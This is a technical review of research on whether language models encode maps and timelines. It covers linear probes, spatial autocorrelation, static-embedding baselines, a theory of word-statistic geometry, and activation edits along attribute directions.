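Longitude is an awkward target for a linear probe because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific. Two points on the equator at 179° east and 179° west are about 222 kilometres apart, but their longitudes differ by 358 degrees. If their activations are nearly the same, a linear probe will predict nearly the same longitude for both, so at least one prediction will be badly wrong.

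Three-dimensional coordinates avoid the jump. For a place with latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\theta$, on a globe of radius 1, they are

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

The two points on the equator become (−0.9998, 0.0175, 0) and (−0.9998, −0.0175, 0), which are close together, as they should be. These coordinates also account for how a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles. At 60° north, it covers half as many kilometres as at the equator.

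jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a linear probe to such coordinates. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70% of its depth. On the 20% of places that he held out for testing, the average distance between the true and predicted points was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

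He measured this distance in a straight line through the Earth, which at 535 miles is almost the same as the distance along the surface. A linear probe's predictions can fall above or below the surface, so part of the error may be in height or depth rather than position on the map.

The experiment covered easier places than the original study because it left out about 7,000 of the 40,000, those whose country the model could not name. The post also doesn't compare the probe's error with that of a latitude and longitude probe on the same places, so its results don't show whether the model encodes a globe or a flat map. With a vector of thousands of entries, linear probes can approximate both kinds of coordinates well. The choice of coordinates determines which errors a probe cannot avoid, and globe coordinates work better for places near the 180th meridian.

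### Geographic patterns without a fitted probe

A regression probe learns from thousands of correct coordinates, so some of the geography in its output comes from its training labels. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, instead looked for geographic patterns in the individual entries of an activation. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct and the names of 6,294 populated places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy, and 4,090 in New York and three neighbouring states. For each place, they averaged the activations over all tokens at each of three layers.

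They then tested whether nearby places had similar values, using a standard measure of spatial autocorrelation called Moran's $I$:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for place $i$, and in the simplest version $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. If four towns along a road have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, in that order, then $I$ is 0.33. If the values alternate between 1 and −1, $I$ is −1. For a large number of places with randomly arranged values, $I$ is close to 0.

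Of the 12,288 entries across the three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a statistically significant $I$ of at least 0.3. But each prompt contained the name of a larger area, such as "Wales" or an Italian province, to distinguish places with the same name. Towns in Wales would therefore have similar averaged activations even if the model had no information about their positions.

Some patterns went beyond the areas named in the prompts. One entry increased gradually from northern to southern Italy, although each prompt named only a single province. Another had high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands and lower ones in large cities. A single entry often responded to several unrelated areas, such as Northern Ireland and New York State.

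To separate these overlapping patterns, De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features, most of them zero for any one input. Theirs used 32,768 features to represent the 4,096 entries of each activation at a middle layer. One feature was active across southern Italy, and another in large cities including New York, London and Milan. A third was active around both Venice and Liverpool, for no obvious reason.

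Only 67 features, or 0.2%, met the same threshold for autocorrelation, and the researchers conclude that the model represents geographic information sparsely and diffusely. But 99.53% of the features were always zero for these place names, and the 67 geographic features make up over 40% of the about 150 that were ever active. The low overall percentage mostly reflects how few of its features the autoencoder used, which the researchers partly acknowledge when they call for a better decomposition.

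### An axis from a few examples

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, needed only a few labelled examples. They worked with embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text and are often available only through a company's online service. They picked pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, such as an early and a late speech, and added up the differences between their vectors:

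$$d = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)$$

The cosine between a new text's vector and $d$ then gives the text's position on the scale. This axis cannot produce a date or a latitude, so the researchers checked only the order of the positions and their correlation with the true values. Their main measure was Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

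For State of the Union speeches by US presidents from 1988 to 2019, three pairs were enough for a $\tau$ of 0.79 with Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01, meaning that about 90% of pairs of speeches were in the right order. OpenAI's older ada-002 reached 0.59. When the speeches were separated by the president's party, $\tau$ with voyage-lite-01 was 0.87 for Republicans and 0.71 for Democrats, while with ada-002 it was 0.72 for Republicans and 0.80 for Democrats.

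Full speeches contain many clues to their date, including topics and names, so these results are weaker evidence of what a model has stored than a test on a bare name. The signal persisted when the researchers masked years, events and people's names, but they call that result preliminary.

For places, the researchers used only the name. With Google's text-embedding-004 and two pairs of examples, $\tau$ was 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude, and the ordinary correlations were 0.80 and 0.94. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from its true position, and they suggest that its many replicas or the common words in its name could be responsible.

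They also tested whether longitude wraps around. They divided well-known cities into three stretches and built an axis for each. The stretch from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan had the highest $\tau$, at 0.85, even though its longitudes jump from positive to negative. $\tau$ was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo. The embeddings evidently have no break at the 180th meridian. This is only suggestive evidence of a circle, because each stretch had its own axis and the text for each city included its country.

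In tests on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, an axis could order the days between its two ends but failed on days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows changes in news content over a particular period and is not a universal direction for time.

### Newer models

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, applied coordinate probes to much newer models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B). Their main aim was to train these models to describe a location from its coordinates. They extracted location descriptions, such as a five-minute walk from the beach, from Airbnb listings, with about 226,000 for Los Angeles and 220,000 for London. They divided each city into a grid and withheld all the descriptions of locations in 20% of the squares.

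Before this training, the models did poorly. In Los Angeles, their descriptions were no more similar to the hosts' own than randomly chosen descriptions were, with similarity scores of 0.40 to 0.44 for the three models and 0.44 for the random choice. This is consistent with the earlier probe results, because those probes recovered coordinates from a well-known name, while this task requires details of a neighbourhood given only coordinates within one city.

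The researchers compared writing coordinates as text with using a continuous encoding, a vector that changes gradually with position. In the withheld squares of Los Angeles, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.533 with text and 0.552 with the encoding. Copying the descriptions of the nearest training locations scored 0.521. Across all three models and both cities, the encoding scored 0.002 to 0.020 higher than text.

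A separate model then had to find the location that matched a description. For London, it ranked the correct spot in the top 1% of the city in 55.1% of cases. Adding descriptions that Gemma generated with the continuous encoding raised this to 56.0%, while adding copied descriptions raised it to 55.5%.

Chu and colleagues gave each language model a description, asked for its coordinates, and probed the activation just before the answer. The probes' errors were smaller in the trained models than in the untrained ones, and usually smallest near the last layer. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes stopped improving about halfway through the model, but they used activations at the name itself, where the model was not about to give coordinates.

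These results provide little evidence about linear encoding in the newer models, because all the probes were MLPs, which the researchers chose to measure how much location information was available in any form. They also tested the probes on descriptions that the language models had seen during training, so the smaller errors could reflect memorised listings as well as a better map of the city.

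## Does the probe find a map, or only countries and centuries?

A regression probe can score well on latitude even if the model encodes nothing about a place except its country. Take Marseille at 43 degrees north, Paris at 49, Oslo at 60 and Tromsø at 70, and suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a French city and (0, 1) for a Norwegian one. The best linear probe gives the first entry a weight of 46 and the second a weight of 65, the average latitudes of the two pairs. Its predictions are off by 3, 3, 5 and 5 degrees. The four latitudes average 55.5, so

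$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{3^2+3^2+5^2+5^2}{12.5^2+6.5^2+4.5^2+14.5^2} = 1 - \frac{68}{429} = 0.84$$

These activations contain no geography. The two latitudes came from the probe's training labels, and the probe puts Marseille and Paris in the same position.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a possible objection to their own results. If a model had a nearly independent yes-or-no feature for each country, only the probe would have learned how the countries are arranged. The same could be true of centuries and dates.

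Their proximity error doesn't show whether the probe finds a map or only countries, because it only counts predictions that land closer to a place than that place's own prediction. In the example, the prediction for Paris is 3 degrees off, and the predictions for the Norwegian cities are 16 degrees away from Paris. No prediction is closer to a city than the city's own, so the proximity error is a perfect 0 for all four.

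### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

A better test is to fit the probe without any places from one country and then apply it to that country. If the countries had unrelated features, the probe would have no information about the missing country's feature and would put all its places at the same default point. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test for each country in turn, and for states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years in the other datasets. The table shows the average proximity errors for Llama-2-70B, where random predictions would score 0.5.

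| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubles but stays well below 0.5. However, a probe could beat 0.5 without knowing where the missing country is. Suppose places lay evenly along a line and the probe placed all of them correctly except those from the missing country, which it put in the middle. The proximity error for those places would average 0.375 if they could be anywhere on the line, or about 0.29 on a disc. The observed error of 0.164 is lower than both, so the features of different countries are probably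 related. The error was slightly lower for the 13B model (0.156) than for the 7B (0.170).

Leaving a century out of the training data makes almost no difference. For most centuries, the data still includes the centuries before and after, and a person who died in 1750 has much in common with people who died in 1690 or 1810, so the probe can place the missing century between its neighbours.

Gurnee and Tegmark also compared the centre of the probe's predictions for each missing country with the country's true centre. The probe usually placed the country in the right direction from the average of the training data, but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them to latitude and longitude.

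Gurnee and Tegmark's test is weak evidence of a map because features for larger regions could produce the same pattern. Suppose the activations have one yes-or-no entry for each country and another for the Nordic region. The training data contains French places averaging 46 degrees north and as many Swedish places averaging 60, but none from Norway. With a very small penalty, ridge regression gives the entries for France, Sweden and the Nordic region weights of −4.67, 4.67 and 4.67. It then predicts 55.3 degrees for any Norwegian place, which is correctly north of the training average of 53 but far south of 65, the average for Oslo and Tromsø. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their test doesn't rule out a hierarchy of such features.

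### Cities, lakes and a mesh of reference points

A probe could also combine separate directions for different kinds of places, such as one for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one kind of entity at a time out of the probe's training data. For Llama-2-70B, the proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and stayed at 0.149 for historical figures. It rose much more for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation for these works remained high. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore suspect that the probe mostly got the order right but shifted the dates, because the types of work are not spread evenly over time.

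This makes separate directions for cities and lakes unlikely, but does not distinguish a map from a list of countries. If the model represented only countries, a Norwegian lake and a Norwegian city would still share the feature for Norway, so a probe fitted to cities would also work for lakes.

Gurnee and Tegmark's own conjecture lies between the two explanations. They suggest that a model represents positions with a hierarchical mesh, in which each place is a mixture of its nearest reference points at several scales. With reference points at 40 and 50 degrees, for example, Marseille would be

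$$0.7 \cdot 40 + 0.3 \cdot 50 = 43$$

and Paris would be 0.1 of the first and 0.9 of the second, which gives 49. Unlike the country features, these mixtures put the two cities in the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods within cities.

If they are right, the difference between encoding countries and encoding a map is partly a matter of degree. A country feature gives a rough location, and a model with enough overlapping features at enough scales has something close to coordinates. The useful question is then how much information the activations contain about a place's location beyond its country.

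### Maps from word counts

Researchers recovered geography from text long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) applied latent semantic analysis to three newspapers. This method gives words similar vectors if they occur in similar paragraphs. They then arranged the names of 50 large US cities on a plane so that names with similar vectors were close together. The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

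They used no coordinates to arrange the cities, so the geography could not have come from labels. But such an arrangement doesn't show which way is north. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the word statistics could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or a map from its mirror image. Gurnee and Tegmark found a similar gap between relative and absolute positions. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) notes that word statistics have also yielded maps from novels, so the places don't need to be real.

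Later studies trained models to predict known attributes from word vectors, as a probe does. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) used logistic regression on Word2Vec vectors to predict hundreds of attributes of 260 countries and 1,645 cities. For countries, latitude and longitude were the easiest numerical attributes to predict. A typical prediction missed the correct position by 7% of the ranked list, compared with 30% for always predicting the average. The method also worked for telephone calling codes, which follow world regions, but not for ISO numerical country codes, which are roughly alphabetical. The vectors therefore helped only with attributes that affect how people write about a country. *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) scored word vectors by how closely a linear transformation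 of them could match the real positions of cities.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared Word2Vec with five early language models on 3,527 cities. Average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, small enough to identify the continent but little more. Compared with a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates, a linear probe had an error 50% lower for Word2Vec, 36% lower for GPT-2 and 56% lower for the larger version of BERT, the best of the language models. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 67%.

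Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the largest model in that comparison had only 345 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of Llama-2-70B. This objection is reasonable, but they did not test static word embeddings on their own datasets, which Barenholtz has since done.

### Static word vectors on the same names

Barenholtz used three standard sets of static embeddings and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. "St. Peter's Basilica" therefore has the same vector in any context, and no layers combine the words into a name. He fitted ridge probes to these averages, using the original split of training and test names.

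The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the death years of historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 and 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, so word associations alone are enough to reach more than half of each score.

To see which words could be responsible, Barenholtz compared the averaged vectors of place names in GloVe, one of the three sets of embeddings, with the vectors of about 16,000 common words. Names of places further east tended to have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west to "ucla" and "purdue". Names of places further south were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words is a coordinate, but some of the correlations with latitude or longitude reached 0.45. When he removed the directions that country names occupy, $R^2$ for latitude fell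 by 0.095 from 0.47, about three times as much as when he removed the directions of comparable random words. Most of the $R^2$ remained, so the probe did not depend only on a name's similarity to country names.

Some of Llama's advantage comes from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Averaging the vectors for "Dallas" and "County" gives the same result for every Dallas County. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The next table compares all the representations on only the 89% of places and 63% of people that have these vectors.

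| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, death year | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match the $R^2$ of Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and of Llama-2-7B on death years. Barenholtz concludes that a high $R^2$ is not enough to distinguish a representation of the world from fixed word associations.

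Pythia and the article vectors have similar $R^2$ scores on coordinates, but their errors differ. Pythia's median error is 1,192 kilometres, and the article vectors' is more than twice that. $R^2$ is based on squared errors, so a few very large mistakes can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia apparently places most locations more accurately but makes some worse mistakes.

The comparison also gives the article vectors an advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector is already matched to the correct place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of much of the data. Their results show that word associations can support this accuracy, but not that Llama relies on the same associations.

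### Order inside countries and centuries

Countries account for 96% of the variation in latitude in this dataset and 97% of the variation in longitude. Barenholtz calculated that predicting each place's position as the average for its country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than for any of the language models. Predicting each person's death year as the average for their century would give an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding.

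He then measured how well each probe ordered places within their country by subtracting the country average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating what was left. A probe that recovered only the country would score 0. For latitude, GloVe scored 0.06, Pythia 0.20 and Llama 0.35. For death years within a century, they scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. Replacing each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for its country, which discards all order within countries, raised $R^2$ for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93.

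Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in choosing the right country or century, which richer word associations would also make easier. But a blurred map or timeline would also have trouble with small distances. Its expected score follows from the published figures. Let $v$ be the share of the variation that lies within groups, and suppose the probe's error is equally large everywhere, with no special role for groups. The expected correlation within groups is then

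$$r = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v + (1-R^2)/R^2}}$$

For death years, $v$ is 0.004, because a century is short compared with the nearly 2,800 years the dataset covers. With Llama's $R^2$ of 0.78, the formula gives 0.12. The next table compares the formula with Barenholtz's measurements.

| Representation | Death year, expected | Death year, measured | Latitude, expected | Latitude, measured | Longitude, expected | Longitude, measured |
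|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The death-year measurements match what a blurred timeline would produce, so they are no evidence that the models sort people into centuries. For places, the measured correlations are lower than the formula predicts, which suggests that countries do matter. The shortfall is proportionally largest for GloVe and smallest for Llama. These numbers are only a rough guide because real errors are not equally large everywhere.

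A further experiment by Barenholtz provides the best evidence that Llama encodes more than countries. He subtracted from each activation everything that a linear map could predict from the place's country, and then fitted a new probe to the rest. $R^2$ fell to 0.01, but only 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so even a perfect ordering of the places within each country could add very little to $R^2$. The new probe's correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Both were higher than the original probe's, whose weights had mainly served to separate countries.

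He next removed from the activations whatever GloVe could predict beyond the country, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing random parts of the same size lowered the correlations by only 0.01. Word associations in the names therefore explain some of the order within countries, but a good deal of it remains in Llama's activations. Part of what remains could still reflect membership of smaller regions, since some names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", include the state.

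For historical figures, the same steps left a much weaker correlation. The correlation within centuries was 0.13 after he removed the century, and 0.03 after he also removed what GloVe could predict.

### Whole continents

Barenholtz also repeated the test of missing groups with whole continents, leaving out one at a time. Every representation did worse than predicting the average location of the missing places. Llama's $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This need not contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's results for countries, because most countries have neighbours in the training data, while a missing continent often requires the probe to predict coordinates beyond the range of its examples. Llama's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees for the Americas, compared with 17 degrees for Africa, which has other continents on both sides.

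The results for time show the same contrast. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people. Llama's median error was 97 to 133 years when one of the three middle periods was left out of the probe's training data, and 337 to 509 years when the first or last was. Llama's overall $R^2$ was 0.19 and Pythia's was 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below 0. This is one of the clearer advantages of the language models, since learning century labels would not help a probe with a period it wasn't trained on.

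### Why word statistics form a map

Theoretical work now explains why static embeddings contain geography at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They assume that for places, or for years, this depends only on how common each word is and how far apart the two are in space or time:

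$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, and $C$ is a function of the distance $d_{ij}$ between them. For instance, after adjusting for how common each year is, 1910 and 1915 should appear together about as often as 1810 and 1815.

Word embeddings compress a table of such pair frequencies by keeping its strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the frequencies depend only on distance, these patterns are waves across the map or timeline. Slower waves are stronger, and the slowest may rise only once from one end of a timeline to the other.

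A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a coordinate. In the simplest case, the positions $x$ run from −1 to 1 around a loop, and three waves give

$$x \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3}\right)$$

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance in position, the first two for 76%, and all three for 83%. The approximation improves more slowly for maps than for timelines because a map has waves in two directions.

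These waves offer another explanation for Barenholtz's results. The strong, slow waves carry coarse position, while the order of nearby places depends on weak, fast waves that are easily lost in noise. A representation built from them would therefore separate countries better than it ordered places within them, even if it had no country features. A probe could also fail on a continent missing from its training data, because the probe is fitted to find a sum of waves that follows a straight line over the places it has seen, and that sum need not stay straight elsewhere.

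The geometry does not depend only on sentences that mention two places or dates together. Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics on pairs of months from a table based on Wikipedia, and the resulting embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. Other seasonal words supplied the order, since "ski" appears more often with December and "beach" with August. The researchers expect the same of geography, because many words are associated with particular regions.

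The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the theory doesn't cover how a language model changes a word's representation in context. Similar waves do appear in a large language model's activations for years and for US states, but the match for the states is only qualitative.

### The dispute over "world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark present their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They conclude that the models have coherent representations of the real world and some basic ingredients of a world model. Feuerstein and colleagues interpret their results with commercial embedding models the same way. Barenholtz replies that static embeddings are such a collection of statistics, and that probes recover much of the same geographic information from them.

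The best defence of Gurnee and Tegmark is that a model can learn a map from word statistics. People write about nearby places together because the places are near each other, so the statistics reflect geography. A system that compresses those statistics into a few directions that vary with latitude and longitude has learned a map. On this view, Barenholtz has shown that static embeddings contain a rough map too. Karkada and colleagues derive the geometry entirely from word statistics and still describe the result as a form of perceptual grounding. Llama's smaller errors and the order that remains within countries also suggest that its map is better than the one in static embeddings.

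If averaged word vectors count as containing a map, as this defence implies, then having a map is a modest achievement and is little evidence that a model can reason about the world. Gurnee and Tegmark do not claim to have shown such reasoning. They say that a map is not by itself a causal world model, and that its role in a larger one is a conjecture.

Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models, and the largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B. He recommends comparing every probe with static embeddings on the same names, and testing cases where word associations point to the wrong answer. For example, a text could place a town somewhere its name and neighbours don't suggest. If a probe recovered the location described in the text, it would be finding information that an average of fixed word associations couldn't easily supply.

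## Editing an encoded attribute and watching the output

A linear map can recover birth years from the activations at people's names even if no later layer uses the direction that the map relies on. To test whether later layers use it, researchers move the activation at a name along that direction to match a different birth year, run the remaining layers as usual, and check whether the model gives a different year.

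A successful edit is better evidence that the model uses an encoded attribute than an accurate readout is. But a large enough change to an activation will disturb almost any answer, so the output has to change to match the edited attribute. Ideally, the model's answers about other attributes should stay the same. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the model may also get the answer from another token or an earlier layer.

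### Inverting an LRE

An LRE predicts the model's output from a subject representation. Hernandez and colleagues inverted it to calculate how the subject representation must change to produce a chosen output. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, they ran the model on a real guitarist, Cat Stevens, and recorded the final activation $o'$. If $s$ and $o$ are the subject representation and final activation for Davis, and $s'$ is the subject representation for Stevens, the LRE implies

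$$o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$$

The anchor cancels out because it is the same for both musicians. Solving for the change in the subject gives $\frac{1}{\beta}W^{-1}(o'-o)$. Edits of this size turned out to be too weak, so the researchers left out the factor $1/\beta$ and used

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They added $\Delta s$ to the activation at "Davis" and had the model complete "Miles Davis plays the". They counted the edit as a success if the first token of "guitar" became the top prediction.

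The full inverse of $W$ works poorly because it magnifies noise. Suppose

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output should change by (1, 0.05). The full inverse divides the first number by 2 and the second by 0.01, so it moves the subject by (0.5, 5). Most of this edit serves to produce the 0.05, which may be no more than an estimation error. A rank-one inverse keeps only the direction on which $W$ acts most strongly and moves the subject by (0.5, 0). The output then changes by (1, 0), which is nearly the target.

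A real LRE matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 such stretching factors, called singular values, and many of them are small. Hernandez and colleagues kept between 17 and 243 of the largest, depending on the relation. Edit success rose as more were kept, up to about 256, and then declined. Faithfulness stayed stable beyond that point, as expected, because small singular values do little harm until the matrix is inverted, which involves dividing by them.

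Edit success in GPT-J averaged 0.81 across relations. The table compares it with faithfulness for some of them.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Edit success |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| University attended | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Native language | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| President's birth year | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Musician's instrument | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Occupation | 0.49 | 0.66 |
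| Company's headquarters | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person's mother | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Edit success was higher than faithfulness for every relation except the comparatives of adjectives and the constellations of stars. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a linear approximation can be good enough for editing even where it doesn't capture the model's whole computation.

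Editing is also easier than reading in one respect. To read an attribute, the LRE must predict the answer from the subject alone. For an edit, the researchers supply the answer as $o'$, taken from the model's own run on another subject, and the map only has to give a change that leads towards it. That may be why an LRE that almost never predicts the right chief executive can still be used to replace one with another in 31% of cases.

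The scores somewhat overstate how well the edits work, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of singular values for each relation based on edit success and checked only the first token of the new answer.

They also compared the edit with a cruder intervention that replaces Davis's whole subject representation with Stevens's. If the inverted LRE recovers the relevant difference between the two musicians, it should work about as well as this swap. For the relations they plotted, the two methods gave similar results, and their success rose and fell together across layers. Replacing the representation at the name's position with either the final activation $o'$ or the decoder head's row for the answer gave different results, so the edit does more than write the word "guitar" there for later layers to copy.

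Both the edit and the swap became less effective in deeper layers, sometimes even where the LRE could still decode the attribute well. Hernandez and colleagues suspect this is because later tokens can still get information about the original subject from earlier layers that the edit doesn't change. Hochman and colleagues' experiments with frozen activations also suggest that this information matters.

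The swap passes this test as well as the edit does, even though it replaces Davis's birthplace and everything else about him along with his instrument. We therefore can't tell from edit success whether an edit changed only Davis's instrument or turned him into Cat Stevens. In one published example, an edited GPT-J gave "walked" as the past tense of "close". A past tense belongs to a particular verb, so the edit may have replaced "close" with "walk".

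### Moving along a birth-year direction

For numerical attributes, researchers can change an activation gradually and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) did this for birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B.

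For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They took the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers, and used partial least squares to find the directions along which it varied most closely with the model's numeric answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

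In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in birth years. The $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best score. These activations differ from those at a bare name because part of the question comes before the name. In "What is the population of Akhisar?", the model has already processed "population" when it reaches "Akhisar".

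To edit an activation $x$, the researchers added a multiple of one direction $u$:

$$x \rightarrow x + \alpha u$$

They varied $\alpha$ in 80 steps across the range they had observed for real names. To keep later layers from undoing the change, they applied it at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. They measured the effect by the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and the number in the model's answer. This correlation is 1 if the number always increases with $\alpha$.

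Karl Popper was born in 1902, and Llama 2 13B answers correctly without an edit. Edits along the fifth birth-year direction found by partial least squares moved the answer from 1880 through 1902, 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The first direction is the most closely related to birth year, but edits along it changed Popper's birth year less consistently. The rank correlation was 0.91, and some answers were out of order, including a jump back to 1619.

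Rank correlation measures only the order of the answers. For the German town of Zittau, the unedited model gave a population of 40,000. The first small step upwards raised this to 10 million, and further steps raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The rank correlation was again 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that numbers common in the training data may cause these jumps. On the published plot for longitude, the average changes and their spread reach thousands of degrees, so some of the recorded answers can't have been longitudes.

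They then tested each direction on 100 new people or places, and on questions about properties it wasn't meant to change. The test also covered area, founding date, and the year a person started work. The table shows rank correlations for Llama 2 13B. The averages in the third column are calculated from the published values.

| Direction edited | Effect on its own property | Average effect on the other eight | Most affected other property |
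|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | 0.90 | 0.58 | Birth year (0.77) |
| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.52 | Birth year (0.62) |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.56 | Start of work (0.84) |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.58 | Birth year (0.68) |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.52 | Death year (0.61) |
| Founding date | 0.70 | 0.55 | Birth year (0.67) |
| Population | 0.65 | 0.66 | Birth year (0.76) |
| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.58 | Area (0.71) |
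| Area | 0.54 | 0.64 | Birth year (0.73) |

The accuracy of a readout was a poor guide to the effect of an edit. Elevation was the hardest property to read but the second easiest to edit. Longitude was hard to edit even though it was easy to read, but it is a special case because its value jumps at the 180th meridian.

Editing one attribute has large side effects on others. Moving along the birth-year direction changed the year a person started work as consistently as it changed the birth year. This is reasonable, since someone born 50 years later would also start work later. But moving along the population direction changed people's birth years more consistently than it changed the populations of places, and no real connection between population and birth year explains that.

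Heinzerling and Inui suggest that models may have a general direction from small to large numbers, and convert a position along it into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. If so, an edit can change a birth year without acting on anything specific to birth years. They think this describes Llama 2 7B better than 13B, which may also have directions for particular properties. They cite an average effect on the intended property of 0.85 for 13B and 0.65 for 7B, with side effects of 0.58 and 0.53. However, the nine published values for 13B average 0.74. Using that average, the gap between intended and side effects is about 0.16 in 13B and 0.13 in 7B, which is little evidence that the models differ.

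### Pinning and removing single neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark tested individual neurons instead of a probe's full direction. A neuron here is one unit in an MLP that computes a single number from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, then adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to that number. The researchers looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as their probes for place or time. No one had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, but some were fairly good predictors of both.

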